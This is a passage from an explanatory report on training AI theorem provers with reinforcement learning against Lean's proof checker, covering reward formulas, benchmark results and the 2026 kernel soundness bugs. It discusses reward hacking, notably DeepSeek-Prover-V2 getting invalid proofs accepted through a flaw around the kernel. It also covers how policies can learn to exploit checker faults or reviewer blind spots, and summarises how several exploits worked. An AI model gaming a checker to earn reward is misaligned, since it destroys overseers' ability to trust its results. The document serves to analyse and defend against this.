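A view between the two camps is that a fallible judge always has to review something, but a checker can greatly reduce how much. Crocker (2019), in *Fetzer*, argued in the same discussion as Ladkin that a specification should be much shorter and simpler than the program, and so contain far fewer errors. Suppose one line in 100 contains an error and a reviewer misses half of the errors. On average, she would miss 25 errors in a 5,000-line program but only 0.25 in a 50-line specification for it. The checker would then compare all 5,000 lines with the specification.

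For some theorems, mechanical checking spares people an enormous amount of reading, because the proof is far longer than the statement. Asperti and colleagues note that the length of a statement puts no upper bound on the length of its shortest proof. More precisely, for a consistent logic strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, no program can compute such a bound. If one could, another program could decide whether any given statement has a proof by trying every possible proof up to that length, and logicians have shown that no program can decide this.

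A short statement is not much help if it depends on long definitions that nobody has checked. The one-line Riemann Hypothesis relies on Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which other people wrote before the proof existed. A theorem in a new field might need dozens of new definitions, and the reviewer would have to read them all. Guarantees that cover more of the real world also need more definitions. Proving what a C program does on a particular chip requires describing the compiler and the chip as well.

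Some requirements are inherently long. De Millo and colleagues mention the payroll of the French National Railroad, which needed more than 3,000 pay rates. A reviewer would have to examine every rate whether it appeared in a program or in a specification. De Millo and colleagues claimed that specifications of real systems are often about as long as the systems themselves and change daily or hourly, while those of algorithms are short and stay the same for decades. If so, reviewing the specification instead of the program saves a lot of work for a sorting function or a cryptographic routine, but little for much business software.

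Even a short specification can be wrong. For example, "the output is sorted" allows a function that always returns an empty list. Reviewers may find it harder to notice a missing requirement than a wrong one, so McCarthy's advice to write redundant specifications is sensible.

The estimate of 0.25 missed errors also assumes that the reviewer misses half of all errors, whatever their source. If the policy writes the specification and earns reward when the reviewer approves it, training can favour the errors she tends to miss. Some Lean users therefore write their main statements with as little AI help as possible.

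### Where the views part

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions:

- **Do provers keep improving against a checker that stays the same?** If they do, success on new theorems should keep rising as training continues, and independent kernels should keep accepting the proofs. A plateau would not show that the checker is unsound, but it would make the checker less useful for training.
- **Can a capable policy defeat the checker?** The best evidence would come from rewarding strong models for proving false statements, then seeing whether they find exploits faster than developers can fix them. Ordinary use says less about this, because few people are trying to break anything.
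- **Does the formal statement say what people meant?** Experts could audit statements written by people and by models, and record how much text they had to read and how many errors they missed. If errors become harder to find after training, that would count against the middle view.
- **How much valuable work can people specify?** To answer this, someone would have to sample real tasks, including unglamorous ones, and measure what it costs to write and review a specification for each.
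- **Does training on checkable work carry over to other work?** Researchers could compare a model before and after such training on tasks that have no mechanical checker, with expert graders who have plenty of time. They would need to measure accuracy and persuasiveness separately, because a model that only became more persuasive would make the weak-grader problem worse.

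## Do provers keep improving against an unchanging checker?

Lean's kernel checks every proof by the same rules, however strong the model that wrote it. In early 2025, provers that made hundreds or thousands of attempts at each problem solved only seven or eight problems in PutnamBench, a set of formalized problems from an undergraduate competition. In August 2026, one system solved all 672. So provers can keep improving against a fixed checker, at least up to that level. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from training against Lean, because developers also used more attempts, better search and stronger base models.

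### One round of training

A team at the Chinese company Kuaishou published a fairly typical version of the training loop. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, started from two existing provers with 7 billion parameters each and repeated these steps:

1. A translation model turns a maths problem in ordinary language into a Lean theorem without a proof.
2. The policy writes a group of 24 attempts at a proof.
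3. Lean compiles each attempt and returns either success or a list of errors. After a failure, the policy can read the errors and try again.
4. Each attempt gets a reward that depends mostly on whether the proof compiled, plus a small reward for correct formatting.
5. The training algorithm makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The last step uses the GRPO advantage, which compares each attempt with the rest of its group. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts and one succeeds, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure:

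```
mean               = 1/16 = 0.0625
standard deviation = √(0.0625 × 0.9375) ≈ 0.242
success            : (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ +3.87
failure            : (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26
```

If a share p of the attempts succeed, each success gets √((1 − p)/p) and each failure gets −√(p/(1 − p)). With eight successes in 16, these are +1 and −1. A rare success is reinforced much more strongly than a common one. That helps when the policy has just found its first proof of a hard theorem, but it would also help a rare exploit become more common.

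### Running out of suitable statements

A group of attempts gives the policy no training signal if all of them fail or all of them pass. Ji and colleagues use DAPO, a variant of GRPO that leaves such groups out of the update.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that a group of 16 contains both successes and failures is

1 − p^16 − (1 − p)^16

This is 81% for a theorem that the policy proves one time in ten, but only 1.6% for one that it proves one time in a thousand. It is also low for easy theorems, at 15% for one that the policy proves 99% of the time. As the policy improves, theorems that used to be useful become too easy, and somebody has to supply harder ones that are still within reach.

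Ji and colleagues dealt with this by attempting each statement eight times before training and keeping only those proved one to four times. This left 3,800 statements for the weaker of their two starting models and 1,700 for the stronger one, which is consistent with the stronger model finding more of the problems too easy. During training, the share of statements on which every attempt passed kept rising. The filter also removes mistranslated statements that are false, since they have no valid proof, but it can't remove those that are true but differ in meaning from the original.

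### Rewards for single steps

Lean's error messages contain more information than a pass or a fail, and some researchers have tried to use it. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026), the policy gets a reward for each tactic as well as for the whole proof. If the proof passes, every tactic in it gets 1. If it fails, the tactics before the first error get −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones get −0.1. The method then subtracts the group's average whole-proof reward from each tactic's reward and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage, but only at the tactic's first token, which is usually its name and so largely determines what the step does.

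If a five-tactic proof fails at the third tactic, in a group with one success in 16, the ordinary advantage is −0.26 for every token. The first tokens of tactics one and two get an extra −0.05 − 0.0625, for a total of about −0.37, while those of tactics three to five total about −0.42. Training therefore discourages the whole proof, but discourages the tactics that worked slightly less.

Under the formula, a group in which every attempt fails still provides some signal. The average is then zero, so tactics before the first error get −0.05 and the rest get −0.1. These values steer the policy away from errors but don't identify which valid step would lead to a proof, because a valid step can also lead to a dead end.

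Kim and Yun trained a 7-billion-parameter prover called STP-Lean on 10,000 samples. They tested it on miniF2F, which covers high-school to olympiad mathematics, and on ProofNet, which covers undergraduate mathematics. With 64 attempts per problem, the results were:

| Reward during training | miniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
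| Tactics only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The combination did best on miniF2F. It made no difference on ProofNet except with 32 attempts, where it raised the score slightly, from 17.2% to 18.6%. With a second prover, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the combination beat the whole-proof reward by only 0.4 points on miniF2F at 64 attempts.

They also removed parts of the method one at a time. On miniF2F with 64 attempts, the score fell from 59.2% to:

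- 58.2% when tactics after the first error no longer counted as errors
- 57.4% when the method no longer subtracted the group's average
- 57.8% when every token of a tactic got the extra reward
- 57.5% when only the last token got it
- 58.7% when valid and faulty tactics in a failed proof got the same penalty, though with 32 attempts this version did slightly better than the full method

The time limit on Lean also mattered. A five-second limit gave the worst results because Lean could not finish checking even some fairly simple proofs. Fifteen seconds worked best overall and sometimes beat thirty. Kim and Yun suspect that the shorter limit favours concise proofs. A time limit makes the checker less complete, but moderate incompleteness seems to have done no harm here.

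Ji and colleagues also tried rewards based on Lean's detailed feedback, but didn't get good results and went back to pass-or-fail rewards. So it is unclear how much step-by-step rewards add. Step-by-step rewards also make training depend on more of Lean, because the results for individual tactics come from the elaborator's error log, while the kernel checks only the finished proof. A bug in the log could therefore cause bad steps to be rewarded without causing Lean to accept a false theorem.

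### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind ran a loop of this kind on a much larger scale with AlphaProof, announced in July 2024 and described in *Nature* in November 2025. A version of the company's Gemini model first translated about a million maths problems into Lean, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Nature Asia (2025) reports 80 million formal statements, or about 80 per problem if both figures describe the same collection.

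AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement. When a bad translation produces a false statement, AlphaProof can still learn by disproving it, whereas a prover that only looks for proofs would always fail.

The part that learns, called the proof network, takes in the current state of a proof (what remains to be shown and which assumptions are available), suggests tactics and estimates how promising the state is. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives its size as 3 billion parameters, but *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) gives it as 30 billion. Before reinforcement learning, the network learned to imitate the next step in human-written proofs from libraries such as Mathlib.

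A tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, then uses these suggestions. Each node of the tree is a proof state, and each branch is a tactic that leads from one state to another. Some tactics split a goal into subgoals that must all be proved. For example, proving "q and p" requires proving both q and p. The search starts with the subgoal that seems to need the most steps, because there is little point in proving the easier ones if the hardest can't be proved.

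DeepMind trains AlphaProof's network on the proofs that Lean accepts, which makes it more likely to suggest the steps in them. AlphaProof can then prove harder statements, and those proofs become training data too. DeepMind repeated this process for weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

AlphaProof also kept training during the contest, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. A very hard problem produces almost no training signal. If the policy succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, and attempts are made in groups of 16, only about one group in 6,250 contains a success. AlphaProof therefore generated variations of the contest problem and trained on the ones it could prove or disprove, until it could solve the original.

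AlphaProof solved three of the six olympiad problems, including the hardest one, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and no program solved the two combinatorics problems. Together the two systems scored 28 out of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. But people translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours.

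AlphaProof also needed help with problems that ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find all pairs". Gemini 1.5 Pro generated hundreds of candidate answers for these, according to a passage of the *Nature* article quoted in the Lean forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). Such guessing is fairly safe with a sound checker, because a wrong answer has no proof. Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged limitations on other kinds of difficult problem.

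### From eight problems to 672

The idea of training a prover on its own proofs that pass the checker is older than AlphaProof. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-f, an early OpenAI prover for the proof language Metamath, found 23 proofs that were shorter than the existing ones and were accepted into Metamath's main library. OpenAI's 2022 prover then used this training loop with Lean.

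*PutnamBench* (2024) started with 640 theorems and has since grown to 672. The table below combines results from Kim and Yun; Ji and colleagues; Wizwand's *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench September 2025* and its later list, *Formal Theorem Proving on PutnamBench*; The Decoder's *Mistral's open-source Leanstral 1.5 aces formal math benchmarks*; and Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover*. Where the table gives two budgets, the first is for miniF2F.

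| System | miniF2F | PutnamBench | Budget | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL | 48.8% | – | 64 attempts | History |
| STP | 56.7% | 8 solved | 64; 3,200 attempts | History |
| Kimina-Prover, distilled 7B | 70.8% | 10 solved | 1,024; 192 attempts | History |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 76.2% (7B) | 47 solved (671B) | 128; 1,024 attempts | History |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32B | – | 86 solved | Attempts with self-correction | History |
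| Seed-Prover 1.0 | – | 331 solved | H20 chip time | History |
| AlphaProof | – | 56.1% | TPU chip time | History |
| Hilbert with Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 462 solved | Repeated attempts | History |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | – | 580 solved | H20 chip time | History |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 100% | 587 solved | – | Recent, open source |
| Aleph | – | 672 solved | $74 and 2,538 Lean checks on average | Best result, August 2026 |

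The trend is clear, but the two highest PutnamBench results, those of Aleph and Leanstral 1.5, are known only from their developers' reports. Aleph also corrected 28 faulty formal statements, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all the corrections. Lean accepted some DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs that turned out to be false.

Sources report different percentages for the same provers. In a press release, Logical Intelligence (2026) reports 86% for its rival Seed-Prover 1.5 and 69% for another rival, Hilbert, while Wizwand lists 87.9% and 70%. Dividing the old counts by the new total of 672 gives the lower figures.

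Budgets are also hard to compare. Pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts passes, made sense when a model wrote a whole proof and submitted it. Newer systems call Lean as a tool, read the errors and revise before submitting. A participant in a Lean forum thread that Xue (2026) started pointed out that k is then no longer well defined. Jiang and colleagues also warn that results from different provers are not directly interchangeable, because the languages, libraries and budgets differ.

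### What produced the gains

More attempts help even when the model stays the same. If a prover solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, it has a 6% chance of solving it in 64 attempts and a 64% chance in 1,024. In practice the benefit is smaller, because the model can't solve some problems however often it tries. The distilled Kimina-Prover solved about 67.2% of miniF2F problems with 128 attempts and 70.8% with 1,024.

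Training can replace some of those attempts. After Ji and colleagues trained the same model, it reached 70.4% with 128 attempts, almost matching its earlier score with eight times as many. Part of that gain comes from letting the model see Lean's errors and revise its proof, rather than from the reward.

Search similarly improved DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5's score on miniF2F. It reached 48.8% with 64 whole proofs and 55.0% using tree search with a budget of 3,200, though Kim and Yun caution that the two budgets count different things.

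The base model seems to matter most for the recent results. Hilbert, a system from researchers at Apple and UC San Diego, combines a general language model with a specialized prover. It solved 88 PutnamBench problems with the open model gpt-oss-120b and 462 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, although other settings may also have differed. G-Research's *The Three Horsemen* (December 2025) reported that a simple agent built on a general model found 213 proofs, compared with 86 for Goedel-Prover-V2, a model built specifically to prove theorems in Lean.

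Seed-Prover is a better sign that provers can improve without just using more compute. Version 1.5 solved 249 more problems than version 1.0 with a smaller listed compute budget (10 versus 18, measured in time on Nvidia H20 chips). But the comparison does not show whether the gain came from better training, a better base model or better search.

Aleph's last few problems show how much effort a prover can now spend on a single theorem. Logical Intelligence gave each problem a budget of $100, retried the unsolved ones with $300 and then $1,000, and finished the last few with up to $500 more. The cheapest proof cost nine cents and the most expensive $1,468.74. One problem took 37,061 calls to Lean. The average per problem implies about 1.7 million calls across the whole benchmark, so even a grader that accepted one bad proof in a million could have produced a false success or two.

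Logical Intelligence had already reported 668 solved problems in January 2026, after 500 and then 637 in earlier runs. Now that provers have finished PutnamBench, it can't show whether they are still improving. It is also public, so models may have seen solutions during training. In the forum thread on AlphaProof, Wieser explains that DeepMind released AlphaProof's Putnam proofs only as PDFs because George Tsoukalas, PutnamBench's lead author, had worried about such leaks.

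New problems are a better test. Axiom Math's *AxiomProver at Putnam 2025* reports that its prover solved 8 of the 12 problems on the December 2025 exam by the end of the competition, and the remaining 4 over the following days. Keeping problems private is another safeguard, and Epoch AI describes a benchmark, ProofBench, that does this with its 100 test problems. Provers also still have room to improve. Lean hosts a public leaderboard of harder formalization problems, where AxiomProver was in first place with 264 solved.

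Research mathematics now provides even longer proofs. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that was given the text of two papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős and a file of seven target theorems, and formalized all seven. The three resulting developments total about 27,000 lines of Lean. The Riemann Hypothesis proof was more than 600 times as long. None of this suggests that provers have reached a limit set by the checker, though published successes leave out the theorems they failed to prove.

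### Progress without a proof checker

To find out whether Lean's soundness makes the difference, researchers would need to compare Lean with a learned judge. Kim and Yun did not make this comparison. They explain that learned models for scoring individual steps need large annotated datasets, which are not yet available for Lean.

A fair experiment would train two copies of the same policy on the same formal statements, rewarding one according to Lean's verdict and the other according to a language model's judgment of its Lean code. Running Lean on everything the language model accepted would then measure q, the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, at every stage of training. If q rose as the policy improved, that would demonstrate the weak-grader problem. If q stayed low, soundness would matter less for training than its defenders think.

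Without such an experiment, the best evidence comes from models that write proofs in ordinary language, which have also improved a lot. DeepSeekMath-V2 was trained to write such proofs with a learned verifier as its grader instead of a formal checker. OpenAI's entry in the 2025 olympiad scored 35 out of 42, enough for a gold medal. One participant in the AlphaProof thread understood that DeepMind's entry that year used Gemini directly, without Lean.

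So provers can improve without a formal checker. One likely reason is that developers can retrain a learned grader as the prover gets better and let it spend more time on each proof. That only works if someone can still tell which of the grader's verdicts are wrong, which gets harder as the proofs get harder.

Natural-language proofs also remain much less reliable. In early 2026, First Proof tested AI systems on ten unpublished research problems chosen by 11 mathematicians. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, systems including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think confidently produced proofs for all ten, but expert reviewers accepted only two. OpenAI's own attempt, with a newer model and some human involvement, did better. The company thought at least six of its solutions were probably right, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps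 in one of the six.

A formal prover can find gaps in an informal proof. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) grew out of a proof that ChatGPT drafted. The researchers had Aristotle, a prover from the company Harmonic, formalize all the results. They noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's draft had a gap, because one of its functions didn't send different inputs to different outputs as it was supposed to. Puzzled that Lean had accepted the result anyway, they translated the formal proof back into ordinary language and found that Aristotle had used a different function that worked. The published paper uses Aristotle's version.

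OpenAI now uses Lean similarly for some of its research results. Zvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account of how it produced the results it announced in August 2026. The model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. An OpenAI researcher added that they had tried other major problems without success. In this workflow, Lean checks finished arguments rather than guiding the search for them. The formal proof may also differ from the one people read. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does contain a solution.

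## Can a capable prover defeat the proof checker?

Provers' results mean little if Lean accepts bad proofs, and in 2026 it sometimes did. In July and August, people working with AI models reported five faults that could make Lean's official kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true and that implies every other statement. One fault led to a "disproof" of a famous conjecture, and the main independent kernel accepted it too. Lean's developers repaired all five faults, and nobody has publicly shown that a model discovered any of them during training. But a year earlier, a prover trained against Lean turned out to be exploiting a fault in the software around the kernel.

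### Logic, kernel and surroundings

A bad proof can get through in three ways. The rules of the logic might allow a contradiction, the kernel's code might depart from those rules, or the system around the kernel might report success for something the kernel never accepted. All the faults described here are of the second or third kind. However, the logic and the code are not always easy to separate. One experienced Lean programmer complains that nobody has written down Lean's type theory in full, so in places the rules are whatever the kernel accepts.

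*Type Checking in Lean 4* lists the kernel's jobs, which include working out types, simplifying terms, deciding whether two terms are equal by definition, and checking declarations of new data types. Those declarations can be complicated, as with a "nested" type in which each node of a tree might hold a list of smaller trees. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily rewrites such a type as several simpler types that refer to each other. The kernel also generates a recursor from a declaration, which is a rule for defining functions and proving theorems by working through the type piece by piece. Several of the 2026 faults were in the code that handles these declarations.

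The software around the proof checker is larger still. Lean users can invent notation and run their own programs while Lean translates a file. Mathematicians find this convenient, but it also lets a file change what the word "theorem" does later in the file. Lean also depends on stored result files, a compiler, a runtime and a library for arithmetic with large numbers.

### An exploit from training

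By May 2025, Lean users had noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2's published solutions included invalid proofs that had passed DeepSeek's checks. At least one of the theorems was true: if the product of n non-negative numbers is 1, their sum is at least n. The proof relied on a well-known inequality between averages, but instead of proving the inequality, the model used a command that only suggests possible next steps.

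GasStationManager (2025), in *A more robust RL pipeline?*, blamed a set-up that DeepSeek shared with other developers, in which the proof checker's verdict is the reward and a model that explores enough will find any flaw that raises its score. Jason Rute, in the same forum thread, thought DeepSeek had trusted the outer layers of Lean too much. If Lean drops a theorem without adding it to its records, the kernel has nothing to check, so "no errors found" doesn't mean that a proof exists. Rute had not seen the model's reasoning, but suspected that it may have mistaken the bad line for a legitimate step. Training can reinforce an exploit whether or not the model recognizes it as one.

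He didn't accept that there would always be such bugs. If developers checked axioms in the kernel and compared each theorem before and after the proof, he expected further exploits to need a true kernel bug or something equally ingenious.

### The summer of 2026

On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel failed to reject undefined variables in one kind of definition. To exploit this, an attacker's code had to run in the same process as the kernel. *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)*, in The Lean Language Reference, notes that such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

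Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no gaps marked "sorry", and Lean accepted it. He released it as a demonstration, partly to promote his company, which uses a different checker with a soundness proof.

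The proof exploited the kernel's handling of nested types, where some arguments escaped type checking. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported it. The first fix came an hour later, according to the Lean team's account, excerpted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Ordinary source code couldn't trigger the bug because the elaborator caught the bad argument, so an attacker had to send the declaration directly to the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* acknowledges that this worked even against comparator.

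An hour from report to repair is impressive, but the bug was exploitable before it was reported. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, so any earlier training run that used one of those versions was open to the exploit.

The developers then searched the kernel for similar problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* lists twelve resulting changes, including the two July repairs. Five fix soundness bugs and one fixes a possible soundness bug. Two of the bugs, the Collatz one and another involving a test for propositions, could also let a false proof pass comparator if the user relied only on the official kernel.

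Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported three more routes to False, which he found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1 (2026-08-21)* describes them:

- The kernel stored the results of earlier equality checks in a way that could change its answers to later ones. An OpenAI agent produced two different exploits from this fault.
- When the kernel tested whether a term was a proposition, it sometimes answered "no" to a malformed term that it should have rejected. A second copy of the same faulty test needed its own repair.
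- A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory, on machines with at least 18 GB of free RAM.

The same release required a newer version of GMP, the library that Lean uses for large numbers, because bugs in older versions could produce incorrect results. Lean's official portable Linux releases had included one of those older versions.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0 (2026-09-14)* attributes the discovery of Selsam's three faults to "AI adversarial testing". At least one outside specialist has wondered whether some of them were first found through reward hacking during training. OpenAI could settle this by publishing how its models found them. If a model found one while trying to earn reward, that would be the strongest evidence yet that capable policies defeat kernels that appear sound without being asked to.

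The security company Trail of Bits found another kind of fault. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean's editor displaying the usual blue check marks next to a few lines that claim to prove the theorem. The proof relied on compiled code, and the compiled version of one string function disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input, which is enough to derive a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault. Trail of Bits discovered this while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining disagreement five days after it.

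### Checking a proof from someone who may be cheating

Lean's developers recommend a sequence of checks, each of which protects against more than the one before. The Lean Language Reference explains the first four, and recent releases recommend the fifth:

1. Look for the blue check marks. They mean that Lean translated the statement and the kernel accepted a proof of it, which is enough protection against honest mistakes in the theorem itself.
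2. List the axioms the theorem depends on. Anything beyond Lean's three standard axioms is a warning, whether it comes from a leftover "sorry" or from compiled code.
3. Replay the stored proof through the kernel with a tool called lean4checker. This catches programs that slipped a theorem into Lean's records unchecked. It doesn't check that the stored files have a valid format, so someone could still craft a malformed file.
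4. Use comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the untrusted proof inside a sandbox and exports it as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it replays that data through the kernel and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one.
5. Run the exported proof through one or more independent kernels.

Besides being unable to run code, the exported file forces the attacker to put the whole argument in a form that anyone can inspect.

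These steps would have caught most of the faults above. Listing axioms exposes the "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, because compiled evaluation adds a fourth axiom. The fault of 22 July did not affect Comparator. A current version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, would have rejected the Collatz proof. The fault in the test for propositions is more worrying, because nanoda accepted that bogus proof too.

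The Lean Language Reference suggests that comparator should only be necessary in high-risk cases such as proof marketplaces and competitions with large rewards. Reinforcement learning resembles such a competition, because it rewards any proof that passes and a policy can submit millions of them. Developers may still prefer faster checks, since they have to check every attempt. Rute's plan would have used a fast checker for training and kept the most rigorous one for final results and periodic tests. That would protect published benchmarks better than training, because the policy could learn to exploit the fast checker between tests.

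Developers have to choose whether to allow compiled evaluation in proofs. GasStationManager found that 11 of Kimina-Prover's published solutions to miniF2F problems used it. At least one used it only to count the elements of a small set, so a ban would probably have denied the prover reward for some legitimate proofs. But external checkers can't check proofs that use compiled evaluation, because they lack access to Lean's compiler.

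### Are the kernels' faults independent?

The estimate that three kernels would all accept a bad proof only once in a billion depends on their faults being independent. The faults found in 2026 show several ways that assumption can fail.

| Fault | Official kernel | nanoda | lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments in nested types (July) | Affected | Not affected, but an older version accepted the Collatz proof through a separate fault | Affected |
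| Stored equality results (August) | Affected | Caught both exploits | – |
| Test for propositions (August) | Affected | Affected | Believed unaffected |
| Runtime counter (August) | Affected | Not affected | – |

A dash means that the release notes don't give a result.

Lean4lean shared the July fault because it was derived from the official kernel. *Lean4Lean*, Carneiro's 2023 announcement, describes it as a direct port of that kernel's C++ code to Lean. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* also describes an experimental kernel that began as a copy of nanoda. Shared ancestry doesn't always predict shared faults, though. In August, nanoda, which was written separately in Rust, had the same faulty test as the official kernel, while the ported lean4lean apparently didn't.

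The Collatz proof got past two kernels in a different way, by exploiting a separate fault in each. Nanoda checked the arguments that the official kernel skipped. But old versions of nanoda failed to verify a name in projections, which are expressions that take one part out of a larger object, like the left half of "q and p". Kumar's proof put an expression that those versions wrongly accepted in an argument that the official kernel skipped.

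Independent kernels offer much more protection from blind trial and error than from a model that can read their source code and plan. Suppose a skilled attacker needs 1,000 hours to find a usable fault in each of two kernels. If the attacker can combine the faults, defeating both kernels takes the sum of those times, about 2,000 hours, plus the work of fitting the faults together. Now suppose a policy finds exploits only by chance. If one attempt in 1,000 fools the first kernel and, independently, one in 1,000 fools the second, only one in a million fools both, and fooling just one earns no reward.

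The two July faults may have been related. Jeremy Chen reported the nanoda fault shortly before Gopinathan's report, and nanoda's author, Chris Bailey, fixed it a week before that report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested that both faults surfaced together because models had recently become good enough to find them. VulnCheck's advisory also says that the official kernel failed to verify the structure named in a projection. If that is right, the programmers of both kernels overlooked much the same check, although Lean's developers classed their change to that check as hardening and didn't call the omission a soundness bug.

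The Lean Kernel Arena addresses the problem by running every listed kernel on a shared set of tests. According to the Arena's *Checker "nanoda"*, nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones. A kernel may accept or reject the proofs in another 30 tests. Many of the invalid tests match known faults and have names such as "nested-unused-param" and "proj-of-stuck-prop". These tests catch old faults that return in any kernel, but they can't show that there are no new ones. Users also don't benefit from a repair until they update their kernel.

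### Paulson's case for a smaller kernel

Lawrence Paulson, one of the creators of the proof assistant Isabelle, drew a more basic lesson from the Collatz episode, that Lean's kernel has too much to do. He makes this complaint in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, where he also acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle.

In the tradition Paulson comes from, only the kernel's handful of basic inference rules can produce a theorem. A separate program constructs recursive functions and new data types from simpler ingredients, and every step has to go through the kernel. A bug in that program can make it fail or construct the wrong thing, but can't make it produce a false theorem. HOL Light, one system of this kind, has a kernel of about 500 lines. Lean and Rocq instead build inductive types and the evaluation of recursive functions into their kernels, which is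 where the Collatz fault was.

Larger kernels have advantages. Lean stores each proof as an object that other programs can check, and long calculations run much faster when the kernel can evaluate functions itself. Paulson's opponents also have a fair point that small kernels have not made provers faultless. A mailing-list message by Kubota quotes Makarius Wenzel, an Isabelle developer, as saying in 2016 that none of these provers had ever been 100% correct. Wenzel argued that even if HOL Light's kernel is provably safe, it runs in a programming environment that isn't. A smaller kernel would have avoided the nested-type fault, but its runtime could still have had an overflowing counter.

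Still, Paulson seems right that size matters more once the author of a proof is searching the checker for faults. People can read 500 lines many times over. Lean's developers are partly moving in his direction. Breitner has written a tool, lean-inductive-models, that translates inductive types into simpler constructions, and it caught both exploits of the stored equality results.

### Kernels with soundness proofs

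Proving a kernel correct is another way to deal with faults that nobody has found yet. John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, made an early attempt in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*. Because of Gödel's theorem, the paper gives two related results instead of a direct proof. With an extra axiom about sets, HOL Light can prove that its ordinary logic is consistent. Without the extra axiom, it can prove the consistency of a weaker logic, which lacks the axiom that infinite sets exist. The weaker result is still reassuring because almost all the implementation bugs found in such systems had involved renaming variables, and those bugs cause a contradiction with or without infinite sets.

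*Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, by Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, later extended Harrison's proof to the rules for making definitions. It also proved that an actual implementation of the kernel follows the rules. Kumar, who led this work, is the same person who published the false Collatz disproof.

For Lean, Carneiro and others are working on a soundness proof for lean4lean. The work has already exposed a soundness bug, but in September 2026 the part about inductive types was unfinished. The July fault involved nested inductive types, and a finished proof would rule out faults like it in lean4lean. lean4lean's users would still have to trust Lean's runtime, which it runs on.

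### A bet of $256

In September 2026, two formal-methods specialists bet $256 on how bad things will get. One, who also works in security, will win if all of this happens within a year:

- Someone publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- The proof attracts discussion among Lean users, for instance because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend time examining it.
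- It nevertheless takes at least 48 hours for anyone to discover that the proof is flawed, either because its statement is subtly wrong or because it exploits a subtle fault in Lean.

The loser will pay a charity of the winner's choice. The security specialist expects companies to train heavily on Lean because it is such a good source of automatic rewards, and reinforcement learning regularly produces models that cheat. He also thinks no one can guarantee the security of a complex system. Some attacks exploit the physics of memory chips, which no proof about software would cover.

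His opponent, who writes Lean extensions for a living, agrees with much of this. He expects models to find more soundness bugs and use them to cheat, but he thinks experts will notice. Code that interferes with Lean has to call unusual functions, which reviewers can search for. The exported proof is inert, so reviewers can load it safely and examine it in many ways, and an exploit that fools the kernel will often look odd in some other test. For example, the bad declaration behind the Collatz proof causes an error if someone writes it out as ordinary source code and gives it back to Lean. He worries more about small exploits hidden in enormous proofs, since a model can produce 100 million lines, and concedes he has thought less about misleading theorem statements.

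The Collatz case supports him so far, because people who examined the proof could tell it was a cheat, and so could Claude. But everybody had reason to suspect a sudden disproof of Collatz. A flawed proof of something mathematicians already believe would probably attract less scrutiny.

### Nobody reads the proofs in training

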